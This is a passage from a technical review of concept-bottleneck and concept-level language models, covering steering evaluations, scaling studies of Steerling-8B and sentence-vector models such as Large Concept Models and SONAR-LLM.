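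The steering scores also depend on the classifier that acts as judge. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) reran the released CB-LLM model and reproduced its Yelp score of 0.95 exactly. They then used the same judge to score texts that their own generator produced after its steering had broken down. The judge counted 92 per cent of these texts as successes, although a second classifier rated their steering success at exactly chance and their perplexity was 432, compared with 17 when steering worked.

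Bing and Shao attribute this to the judge's tendency to call garbled text positive. That can't be the whole explanation, since the judge also accepted 83 per cent of the texts that were meant to be negative. CB-LLM's Yelp reviews have low perplexity, so they are unlikely to be garbled in the same way. But the result shows that a high steering score means little unless fluency is measured on the same texts.

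### From class labels to open-ended text

In all four experiments, the concepts were the datasets' class labels. Every news story had exactly one of four topics, and every Yelp review was either positive or negative. Sun and colleagues say that similarity scores could supply finer concepts for generation, as they do in the classifier, but they didn't test this. The steering results therefore show that a person can choose among 2 to 14 mutually exclusive kinds of text when the model writes from scratch. They don't show whether a person could make a half-written answer mention price without changing its subject, or combine "overpriced" with "good food".

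The same applies to the unsupervised channel, where removing a four-way topic label leaves nearly everything else in place, including every unnamed concept. With thousands of concepts, many would be needed to predict ordinary words, so separating the channels would be much harder. This problem is far larger in Steerling-8B, which has more than 33,000 named concepts and also uses an unsupervised channel.

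Sun and colleagues also built a more practical system, a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot identified harmful requests with 99.96 per cent accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91 per cent of the time. It uses separate units to describe the text so far and to control the text that follows, whereas in the other experiments the same unit did both.

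Bing and Shao tested combinations of concepts with a generator that controls four attributes of a restaurant review: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. An encoder turns a review into a concept code with 32 numbers per attribute, and the code then modifies every layer of the generator. To request a new review, a user needs a code for the desired combination. One way to get this code is to adjust its numbers until the model's own concept classifiers predict the right attributes. On real reviews, this method's accuracy, averaged over the four attributes, was 41 to 47 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent by chance. The generated texts were repetitive or off topic.

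The adjusted codes satisfied the classifiers but were three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. Bing and Shao then trained a small network to predict the average code for each combination. On a combination missing from the training data, this raised accuracy to between 55 and 76 per cent, depending on the base model. The best existing method for controlling several attributes was still more accurate with the same base model, at 68.7 per cent against 61.5.

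Other interventions could fail in the same way, because a concept layer can register a value correctly even when the rest of the model can't use it. CB-LLM is probably less vulnerable, although it sets units to 100. Its named units feed straight into the logits, so an extreme value makes certain words much more likely but doesn't pass through further layers at that position. In Bing and Shao's generator, the disturbance grew from layer to layer in both models they examined, severely in Llama-3.2-1B and more mildly in GPT-2.

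*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a test closer to open-ended writing. It uses 100 concepts, such as religion, space and war, and 30 openings taken from news stories. GPT-4o-mini scores the continuations at several steering strengths for fluency and for how far they moved towards the concept. Using several strengths shows the trade-off between these two scores, and avoids relying on a single strength that might happen to suit one system better.

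### A bottleneck in the middle of the network

CB-LLM's concept layer comes after the transformer has done most of its work. *Concept Layers* instead puts one between two transformer layers, so the later layers have to work from the concepts. It also needs no concept labels. The method runs each concept's name or description through the layers before the insertion point and scales the resulting vector to length one. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix *M*, and *l* is the model's vector for a text at that point, then

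concept scores = M l

l′ = M⁺ M l,

where M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of *M*, turns the scores back into a vector for the next layer. Suppose *l* is (3, 2, 5) and the vectors for two concepts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The scores are 3 and 2, and the rebuilt vector is (3, 2, 0). The 5 is lost because neither concept points in that direction, and there is no unsupervised channel to carry it.

A short training phase then teaches the later layers to imitate the original model despite the loss. The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because changing them would change what the concept vectors mean. For the same reason, a second concept layer has to go deeper than the first.

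The concepts come from Wikipedia's category system. To find concepts that distinguish between texts, a search starts with broad categories and adds a subcategory if its score varies more across a sample of texts than its parent's does. For Yelp, the 100 chosen categories include "Economy", "Pubs" and "Food and drink", but also "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai", so high variance evidently doesn't guarantee relevance to restaurant reviews.

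The researchers tested the method on a six-layer sentence encoder with 384-dimensional vectors, and trained a new classifier on its output. With one layer of 100 Yelp concepts, accuracy was 90.84 per cent, against 90.78 for the original, and the two models gave the same prediction for 94 per cent of reviews. The rebuilt vectors can vary in at most 100 dimensions, so the task clearly did not need all 384. To show that the concepts' names matter too, the researchers would need to compare the result with 100 random directions.

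There is less evidence for intervention. Scaling down "Economy" turned some negative verdicts positive, and the paper quotes three reviews that praised the food or the waiter but complained about price. It doesn't report how often this happened or how many of the reviews whose verdicts changed mentioned price. The Yelp list also contains "Trade", and if its vector points in a similar direction to the one for "Economy", reducing "Economy" alone would leave some information about price.

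The paper leaves text generation to future work. Its results don't transfer easily to generation because a generator has to recover names, grammar and exact wording from a hidden state, while a review classifier can still work after losing most of that state's dimensions.

### Concepts for a whole sequence

Some concepts apply only to a complete sequence. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Its 718 concepts include a protein's electric charge, its tendency to repel water and the organism it comes from. These concepts describe the whole protein, just as "complaint" describes a whole text rather than any one word in it.

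The model is a masked language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides, so a special token at the start can collect information from the whole protein. A concept network reads that token's hidden state and estimates a value for each concept. The model multiplies each value by a learned vector for that concept and supplies the results to every hidden position. Each of these positions also gets its own vector, not tied to any named concept, which represents information the concepts don't capture. The model therefore predicts each token separately but uses the same concept values for the whole sequence.

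Ismail and colleagues trained the models, which have between 24 million and 3 billion parameters, from scratch. They used an orthogonality loss instead of an adversary to separate the named and unnamed parts. This loss penalises the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which pushes them towards a right angle. Madsen and colleagues trace it to earlier concept bottlenecks for generative models.

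The named and unnamed parts can be orthogonal and still carry the same information. If the named part is (*x*, 0) and the unnamed part is (0, *x*), they are orthogonal for every value of *x*, but *x* can be recovered exactly from either one. An adversarial classifier would detect the copy. The researchers acknowledge that their loss encourages separation but doesn't ensure it, and that some concept information can remain in the unnamed part.

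Control is much easier to test in proteins than in prose, because standard software can calculate many of a protein's properties from its sequence, without a language model to judge the result. In the main test, the researchers hid 5 per cent of a protein's amino acids, raised or lowered one of 14 concepts, and let the model fill the gaps. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, and on average about three times as far as in models that received the concepts as extra inputs. When the researchers changed charge and water repulsion one after the other, both moved the right way in 94 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

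Part of the advantage comes from choosing which amino acids to replace. The researchers estimated how much each amino acid affected the concept and hid those that mattered most, which made control about twice as effective as when they hid amino acids at random. They hid amino acids at random for one of the two comparison models, which gave the bottleneck model an advantage in that comparison. They used the same selection method for the other model, and it still did clearly worse than the bottleneck model.

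The linear output layer also let the researchers predict a failure. They deliberately scaled the values for one concept, aromaticity, so badly that a small model could hardly learn it. The weights from that concept to the amino acids were close to zero, which implied that changing the concept would have no effect, and an intervention confirmed this. In a correctly trained model, the weights matched known chemistry, with acidic amino acids lowering the charge and basic ones raising it.

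Ismail and colleagues suggest that the design could extend to autoregressive models, but the special token would need to change because, under causal attention, a token at the start can't attend to later tokens. When the model writes the first word of a review, it also has no complete review whose tone it could measure. A user would have to set the whole-text concepts in advance, or the model would have to update its estimates as it writes.

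### Concepts at several layers

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) combine token scores with a summary of the whole text at several layers. Small modules at selected layers convert each token's hidden state into concept scores. A learned gate can suppress a concept at one token and let it through at another. At each of these layers, the system then takes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights it learns from the concept scores. Unlike with a maximum or a plain mean, training determines how much each token counts.

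The final classifier receives only these summaries, but they don't alter the hidden states passed between the transformer's layers. The explanation therefore covers how the classifier uses the concepts, not how the transformer computes them. Training uses no concept labels. Language models name each concept afterward, based on the phrases that activate it most, so the names might not fit.

In a test with 28 emotion labels, an ordinary RoBERTa had an average F1 score of 0.523 across the labels, and the concept model scored 0.459. Reading several layers didn't help, since a version that read only the last layer scored the same. Removing the extra training terms that encourage distinct concepts also made little difference, so most of the drop seems to come from forcing the prediction through the bottleneck. Starting from a RoBERTa already trained on the task and freezing it raised the score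 to 0.509. But its hidden states already contain most of the answer before the concept modules read them, so the concepts may partly duplicate that answer.

Ranjbar and colleagues also had a Qwen model fill in a missing verb, choosing from its full vocabulary. Removing the concepts that contributed most to the right word had a much stronger effect than removing random ones, so the model relied on them. But a matched model without concepts was better at ranking the right word, so the concept path lost information needed to predict even a single verb.

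Researchers have also begun to combine bottlenecks with features found after training. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most features in sparse autoencoders for vision-language models were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and that concepts users wanted were often missing. They removed the least useful features and added a small bottleneck for concepts chosen by the user. On their own measures, this improved interpretability by 32 per cent and steering by 14.5 per cent across vision-language and image-generation tasks. The remaining features could partly replace an unsupervised channel, and people could still inspect them, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this for text generation.

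## What a concept layer costs as models grow

CB-LLM usually predicted text somewhat worse than ordinary fine-tuned models, but Sun and colleagues tested it only on already trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with size. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes from scratch, with and without a concept layer, and concluded that the layer makes predictions worse by a small, fixed amount. Their evidence that the gap doesn't grow is fairly good over the range they tested, but their evidence that it is small or fixed is much weaker. Their layer also lets information bypass the concepts.

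The layer splits the last hidden state into three vectors:

h = named part + unnamed part + residual term

The named part is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts. The unnamed part, or unsupervised channel, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual term is whatever these two sums don't capture.

### How the scaling study works

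Madsen and colleagues compared autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens. Theirs generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the tokens within each block in any order before starting the next.

A run's compute is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. With a fixed budget, researchers can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less. Both extremes give a high loss, so there is a best size in between. For each kind of model, Madsen and colleagues chose four budgets, trained four to six sizes at each, and used a parabola to estimate the best size and its loss. They then fitted a curve through the four best losses:

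best loss = a × (compute)^α

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope α, the scaling exponent. For the plain autoregressive models α was −0.060, so ten times the compute multiplies the best loss by 10^−0.060, or about 0.87. A second exponent, 0.528, describes how the best number of parameters grows with compute, so ten times the compute multiplies that number by about 3.4.

Compute budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the plain models, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for the concept models, a factor of 31. The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the range is that wide only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no plain counterpart.

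### Most of a tiny model, little of a large one

The table shows how much of each model the concept layer takes up, leaving out the token embeddings.

| Parameters without the layer | Parameters with it | Layer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 1.51 billion | 1.72 billion | 12% |
| 5.69 billion | 6.01 billion | 5% |

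The concept layer accounts for about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues project less than 1 per cent for the largest models. The share falls because the list of concepts stays the same, so the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the transformer grows with the number of layers times the square of that length.

However, the researchers eventually want millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors the same length as the hidden state, one to detect it and one to represent it. With Steerling-8B's 4,096 dimensions, a million named concepts would take about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly doubling the model's size.

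The study's compute figures also leave out labelling. Steerling-8B's labels came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model that processed about 1.5 trillion tokens. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, labelling adds about 2 per cent to the training compute.

### Is the cost a small, fixed offset?

If the layer's effect on loss were a fixed offset, the lines for models with and without the layer would be parallel, so their loss exponents would match. The table gives the exponents and their 90 per cent intervals from the June 2026 version of the paper by Madsen and colleagues.

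| Model | Parameter exponent | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) |

In both pairs, the loss exponents differ and their intervals don't overlap. The concept models improve faster with compute, so the gap narrows over the tested range. The narrowing probably won't last. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the smallest concept models carry a layer several times the size of their transformer, which raises their loss and makes the line of loss against compute steeper. Once this effect fades, the two lines could run parallel or diverge, and the tested budgets are too small to show which.

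A related fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Adding the concept layer lowered this estimate from 1.86 to 1.19 for autoregressive models. The small models' handicap is a more likely reason for the drop than the literal reading, which is that a large enough concept model would easily beat a plain one.

Adding the concept layer raises the parameter exponent for autoregressive models and lowers it for diffusion models, so the layer has no consistent effect on how the best model size grows with compute. The rise is clear because the intervals don't overlap, but the fall could be due to chance. An appendix to the August version gives the exponent for diffusion with concepts as 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in its table, and if 0.686 were right, the exponent would rise for both kinds of model. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so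 the exponents for the best size and the best amount of text should add up to about 1, but in these fits the sums range from 0.88 to 1.15.

At 10²⁰ operations, a rough estimate puts the loss of diffusion with concepts about 0.2 above that of plain diffusion. The estimate is rough because Madsen and colleagues plot the losses without listing them, and the paired models share only two exact compute budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹. The straight-line fit for diffusion with concepts implies a best loss of about 3.6, and the plot for plain diffusion models suggests something near 3.4. A gap of 0.2 would mean that the concept model typically gives the correct token about 18 per cent less probability. At its rate of improvement, it would need a little over twice the compute to reach the same loss as the plain model.

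The autoregressive plots suggest at least as large a performance penalty. The lowest loss marked on the axis is 2.6 for the plain models and 2.8 for the concept models, even though the concept models' largest budget was three times as big. Axis labels are poor evidence, and the layer is still a substantial part of models this small. But a penalty equivalent to needing twice the compute wouldn't be obviously small.

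The idea that a concept layer carries a fixed penalty comes from a December 2025 study by Ismail and colleagues, which compared models with and without the layer at three sizes, using the same transformer for both. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same, and the fitted lines were nearly parallel. However, because the transformers are the same, the models with the layer are larger, and average accuracy can hide differences in how well models predict ordinary text.

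### Steerling-8B against its forecast and its peers

Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The straight line predicted 2.25. A formula that allows for a minimum loss did much better:

loss = E + A/(parameters)^α + B/(tokens)^β

The predicted loss was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is close for a prediction based on runs that used at most 1/250 of the compute, though some luck may have been involved, since the interval for *E*, the minimum loss, ran from 0.14 to 2.47. The comparison can't show how much the concept layer raises the loss at this size, because every model in it has one.

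Benchmarks provide an indirect comparison. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
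| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11 per cent below the other models' average of 57.8, close to the paper's description of "within ~10%". That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. LLaDA is the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model. It scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute. After both had been trained to follow instructions, LLaDA led by 21 points on a different set of six tests (54.7 against 33.6).

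The masking schedule and the training text account for part of this gap. During the main training run, Steerling-8B's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak as the schedule hid more tokens. The training text also contained little maths or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with less masking and more maths and code, raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4. To find the concept layer's share of the remaining gap, Guide Labs would have to train a diffusion model without the concept layer on the same text with the same schedule.

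### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether larger models become easier to interpret, using four measures.

**Concept loss** is the average error in predicting which concepts the labelling model assigned to a chunk. Nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk, so the losses are tiny and hard to judge. Steerling-8B scored 0.002, while a detector that gave every concept the same probability would score about 0.0027 if a typical chunk had 10 labels. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports a clearer measure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it.

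**Concept independence loss** measures whether the named and unnamed parts vary together, but detects only linear relationships. It uses covariance rather than correlation, so shrinking the vectors also lowers it.

**Concept contribution** is the share of a token's logit that comes through concepts:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The bars mean that the sign is ignored, so effects that cancel still count in full. If named concepts add 5 to a logit, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual term adds 1, the contribution is 91 per cent even though the concepts' net effect is zero. The measure also combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts add 0.5, the unnamed ones 4 and the residual term 0.5, the contribution is 90 per cent, but the named concepts supply only 10 per cent. Guide Labs reports a combined share of 87.6 per cent for Steerling-8B but not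 the share from named concepts. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of a prediction has a human-readable explanation.

**Known concept alignment** tests whether each named concept's vector promotes suitable tokens. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens the concept promotes most match its name and description. For "academic publishers", suitable tokens would include "Penguin" and "ISBN".

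All four measures improved with compute for both autoregressive and diffusion models. Compute explained between 49 and 75 per cent of the variance among the trained models. Fitting parameters and tokens separately raised this to between 62 and 94 per cent, partly because that formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes from these fits that larger models mainly detect concepts better and separate the named and unnamed parts more cleanly, while training on more text mainly improves alignment. No single way of dividing a compute budget between model size and text is best for all four measures.

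The next table compares both sets of forecasts with Steerling-8B's results before and after instruction training.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
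| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs presents the independence result as better than predicted, which is true of the forecast from compute alone. The more detailed formula, which fits the small models better, predicts 0.62. The actual value is two and a half times that, so the result is worse than this formula predicted.

Training choices also strongly affect this measure. It rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, fell during training on the extra 150 billion tokens, and nearly doubled during instruction training. In the small diffusion models, the final phase of training cut it by a factor of 3 to 10. Scale may therefore not be the main influence on how well the two parts separate.

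Whether detection improves also depends on the measure. In the December study, AUC stayed flat as models grew. The two findings are compatible, because a model's probabilities can become more accurate without changing how it ranks the examples.

### What happens without the residual term

The residual term is whatever the two concept parts leave over, so adding all three gives back the original hidden state. If *h* is (3, 2, 5), the named part (2, 0, 0) and the unnamed part (1, 1, 4), the residual term is (0, 1, 1). After training, the layer therefore passes on everything it receives, which lets us divide up the model's prediction without restricting it. During training, the researchers randomly removed the residual term some of the time, which pushed the model to rely on the two concept parts.

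They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer without the residual term. Its loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent, against 36 per cent with the residual term. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the term cut the model's advantage over guessing by nearly half. Concept contribution was 100 per cent, but only because nothing else could contribute.

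This is the strongest evidence that a true bottleneck would hurt performance, even with 101,196 unnamed concepts. It also seems to conflict with the December study, which described a layer without a residual term and reported almost no loss of accuracy. However, Guide Labs found that removing the residual term from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model may have needed the term less, or the random removals may have trained it to work without it. Benchmarks with a few fixed answers may also miss damage that would appear when the model writes freely. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text without the residual term would help settle this.

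Raising the number of unnamed concepts from three to five for every named one didn't noticeably improve any measure. Madsen and colleagues didn't report a test with fewer than three, which would have shown how much the model depends on unnamed concepts. They compressed the unnamed concepts' vectors, which cut the number of parameters in this part of the layer by a factor of about 15 in Steerling-8B. In the smaller test model, compression left accuracy unchanged but lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, as more of the prediction came from the residual term.

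Another test showed that a model's concepts can lose their meaning without the model getting worse at language. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels. When they kept doing this half the time, alignment reached about 3.7. When they gradually stopped, alignment stalled near 2.6, but loss and benchmark scores were unaffected.

### Autoregressive models and outside tests

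The largest autoregressive concept models in the study used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute. Madsen and colleagues forecast that one trained with as much compute as Steerling-8B would reach a concept contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 4.2, but they haven't trained one. The lack of a test at that scale matters because most deployed language models are autoregressive. The researchers argue that diffusion suits concepts better, since it predicts several tokens together and a concept often covers several tokens. If they are right, Steerling-8B's results may overstate how well an autoregressive model of the same size would do.

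Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have repeated the scaling study. A pseudonymous forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions. Each named concept does add a term to the logits, which partly answers the objection. But that term may be small, and the earlier layers may have determined the decision in some other way.

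*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether setting Steerling-8B's concept values by hand could correct the model's errors. It also tested other methods on an ordinary Qwen model. Its title states that such methods "cannot correct language model errors". The paper describes all 33,732 named concepts as medical, but they also cover subjects such as elections and cooking, so the failure may partly reflect a poor match between the concepts and the errors.

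## Making the concept the unit of prediction

So far, researchers have built bottlenecks with named concepts only inside models that still learn by predicting tokens. Other researchers have changed what the model predicts to a whole sentence, a group of tokens, or any word with the right meaning. Many of their papers call the new unit a concept. Shani warns that "operating above the token level" is easy to mistake for "operating over human concepts". The hourglass transformer, for example, merges tokens into coarser units only to save computation, and nobody claims that those units are ideas.

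### Predicting the next sentence as a vector

Much of this work builds on Meta's Large Concept Model of December 2024. Earlier sentence-level models had picked the next sentence from a fixed list of candidates, or had kept token-level connections between sentences. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, removed both restrictions. They define a concept as an abstract idea and, for their experiments, treat every sentence as one concept. The model writes in three steps:

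1. **Encode.** A frozen encoder turns each sentence so far into a SONAR vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. **Predict.** A transformer reads these vectors in order and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
3. **Decode.** A frozen decoder turns the predicted vector into words.

*SONAR* (2023) introduced the vectors, which Pochinkov and colleagues later used to decode upcoming paragraphs. It trained the encoder and decoder largely on translation, so a sentence and its translation should have similar vectors. The transformer between them therefore doesn't need information about the input or output language. Its sequences are also at least ten times shorter than a token model's, if a sentence averages 10 to 20 tokens.

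The obvious way to train the transformer is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one, but this favours predicting an average when a text can continue in several ways, as it usually can. Suppose two next sentences are equally likely, with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Always predicting the first gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Predicting the midpoint, (0, 0), gives an error of 1 every time. The midpoint therefore has the lower expected loss, even though it may not be the vector of any sentence.

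This seems to be what happened to Base-LCM, the version trained this way. On web text, its predictions were closer to the true vectors than those of the best-known alternative, the Two-Tower model described below (a distance of 0.204 against 0.265). But when the researchers decoded the predictions into text and encoded that text again, both models were 0.261 away. Base-LCM's sentences also had little to do with what came before. GPT-2 predicted them slightly worse when given the ten preceding sentences than without them.

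Two other designs avoid averaging. The first uses diffusion, here in the sense familiar from image generators. In training, the researchers mix a true sentence vector with random noise,

noisy vector = α × true vector + σ × noise,

and the model learns to recover the true vector from the noisy one and the preceding sentences. To write, it starts from pure noise and refines it in 40 steps, so different starting noise can lead to different sentences. One-Tower does all of this in a single transformer, while Two-Tower reads the context with one transformer and removes the noise with another.

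The second design, Quant-LCM, builds each vector from entries in 64 fixed codebooks, each containing 8,192 entries. The entry from the first codebook gives a rough version of the vector, and each later one corrects what is still missing. One variant predicts the missing part as a vector, and the other predicts which entry to use. Sentences rebuilt from these entries kept only about 70 per cent of the original SONAR reconstruction score.

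Barrault and colleagues trained each version with about 1.6 billion parameters, then tested it on writing stories. They used ROUGE-L to measure how much of the wording matched a reference story, and a separate model to score coherence from 0 to 1.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Quant-LCM, predicting entries | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Quant-LCM, predicting vectors | 30.9 | 0.85 |
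| One-Tower diffusion | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Token model with 1.4 billion parameters | 34.9 | 0.98 |

The diffusion models came close, but the slightly smaller token model, trained on the same text, scored highest on both measures.

### Summaries, fluency and languages

Barrault and colleagues then scaled Two-Tower to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences. They tested it mainly on summarising. These are the results on XSum, a set of news articles. Fluency and coverage are probabilities from automatic classifiers.

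| Summary written by | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Covers the main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model, 7B | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| People | – | 0.99 | 0.42 |

On XSum, the concept model's wording was closest to the human summaries, but it scored lowest on coverage and fluency. The researchers suggest that the classifiers used for these two scores may give higher scores to text by language models, since human summaries also scored below the token models. Human summaries did score lower on coverage for XSum and on fluency for a second news dataset. But they had the highest fluency on XSum, so such a bias can't explain the concept model's low fluency there. When the task was to expand a summary into a full article, the concept model's fluency fell to 0.47 on one dataset, against 0.84 to 0.96 for the token models.

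The model's best results were in languages other than English. Although it was trained only on English, it could summarise news in 42 languages because SONAR encoded the input and decoded the output. On the six tested languages that both it and Llama officially support, it averaged 20.2 on ROUGE-L against Llama's 19.7. It also scored above 20 in several languages with little training text, including Burmese and Hausa. How well this works in a given language depends on how well SONAR's vectors represent that language. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which presents a successor, reports how often each system fails to match a sentence with its English translation. The original SONAR's error rate is 5 per cent for Afrikaans but 55 per cent for Acehnese in Arabic script. The successor lowers these rates to 1 and 37 per cent.

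### Why a sentence is an awkward unit

Barrault and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with predicting whole sentences. A token model can assign a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, but the number of possible sentences has no practical limit. Even with a long context, the next sentence is more uncertain than the next token. Their diffusion models can generate a plausible sentence but can't readily compute its probability, which rules out the usual ways of comparing candidates.

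Sentences also vary in how many concepts they contain. The researchers consider that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, but that splitting it doesn't necessarily separate them. I'd put the limit lower, because the lobster review makes three separate judgements in fewer than 50 characters.

Most sentences also never recur, even in a very large corpus, so a sentence model rarely has the same target twice. A token model is trained on "rude" in thousands of contexts and can learn what they share. A broader unit, such as "complaint about service", would recur more often than a sentence, but it would leave out the names and numbers a model needs to write the sentence.

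Finally, the vectors can be fragile, meaning that a small error in one changes the decoded text a lot. The researchers added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and decoded the results. Longer sentences were more fragile, and those above 250 characters were very hard to handle. The most fragile 5 per cent were mostly links, references, identification codes, numbers and text that switched language. The researchers warn that the facts in such sentences may easily be decoded incorrectly.

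### Training the vector on the words it produces

A squared-distance loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the decoded sentence. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev et al., 2025) replaces it with the ordinary token loss. The model still predicts one SONAR vector per sentence. The frozen decoder uses this vector to assign probabilities to the tokens of the real next sentence, and the error passes back through the decoder to the model. This removes the need for diffusion. It may also reduce the averaging problem, since a vector can leave two sentence openings possible until the decoder selects one.

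The researchers trained models of five sizes on simple children's stories. GPT-4o graded, out of ten, the stories written by the largest models, which correspond to a token model with 900 million parameters.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion concept model | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
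| Squared-distance concept model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Changing the loss helped considerably, but SONAR-LLM stayed well behind the token model. When both had to write only the third sentence of a story, they tied on ROUGE-L at 39.4. The gap may come from small errors that build up over a whole story, although word overlap with a single reference is also a crude measure.

A token model came first in both studies, but the diffusion model did much worse here than in Meta's tests, where it nearly matched the token model. The two studies used different model sizes, training text and measures of coherence, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

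On XSum summaries, a 1.3-billion-parameter SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 against 20.2 for the token model. It fell further behind (15.5 against 19.3) on CNN/DailyMail, where good summaries reuse more of the article's wording. When the model had to retrieve an exact number from a long text, it succeeded 21.6 per cent of the time with the decoder frozen and 41 per cent once the decoder could adapt. This fits Meta's finding that SONAR vectors of numbers are fragile.

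Dragunov and colleagues calculate that their design needs less computation than a token model once a text exceeds about 4,096 tokens. They assume 60 tokens per sentence, at least three times Meta's figure. Shorter sentences would mean more vectors to process, so a text would have to be longer before the design saved computation.

### Sentences as memory, tokens as output

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) presents Thought Gestalt, a model that only partly makes the concept the unit of prediction. It predicts tokens as usual but can attend directly only to tokens in the current sentence. It also has a memory of up to 40 vectors, one for each earlier sentence. It makes each vector from a middle layer's hidden state at a special end-of-sentence token.

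When the model predicts a token badly, the error passes back through the memory and adjusts the weights that produced the earlier sentence vectors. The model therefore learns to store in each vector whatever helps predict later sentences, without a training target that specifies the vector's contents. Cutting this error path eliminated the gains.

With 85 million parameters and 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, the model reached a perplexity of 23.2, against 24.0 for a matching GPT-2. The researchers estimate from runs at several sizes that GPT-2 would need 5 to 8 per cent more text, or 33 to 42 per cent more parameters, to catch up. The parameter range exaggerates the model's advantage, because extra parameters help only slightly with so little text and GPT-2 would need many of them to close a small gap.

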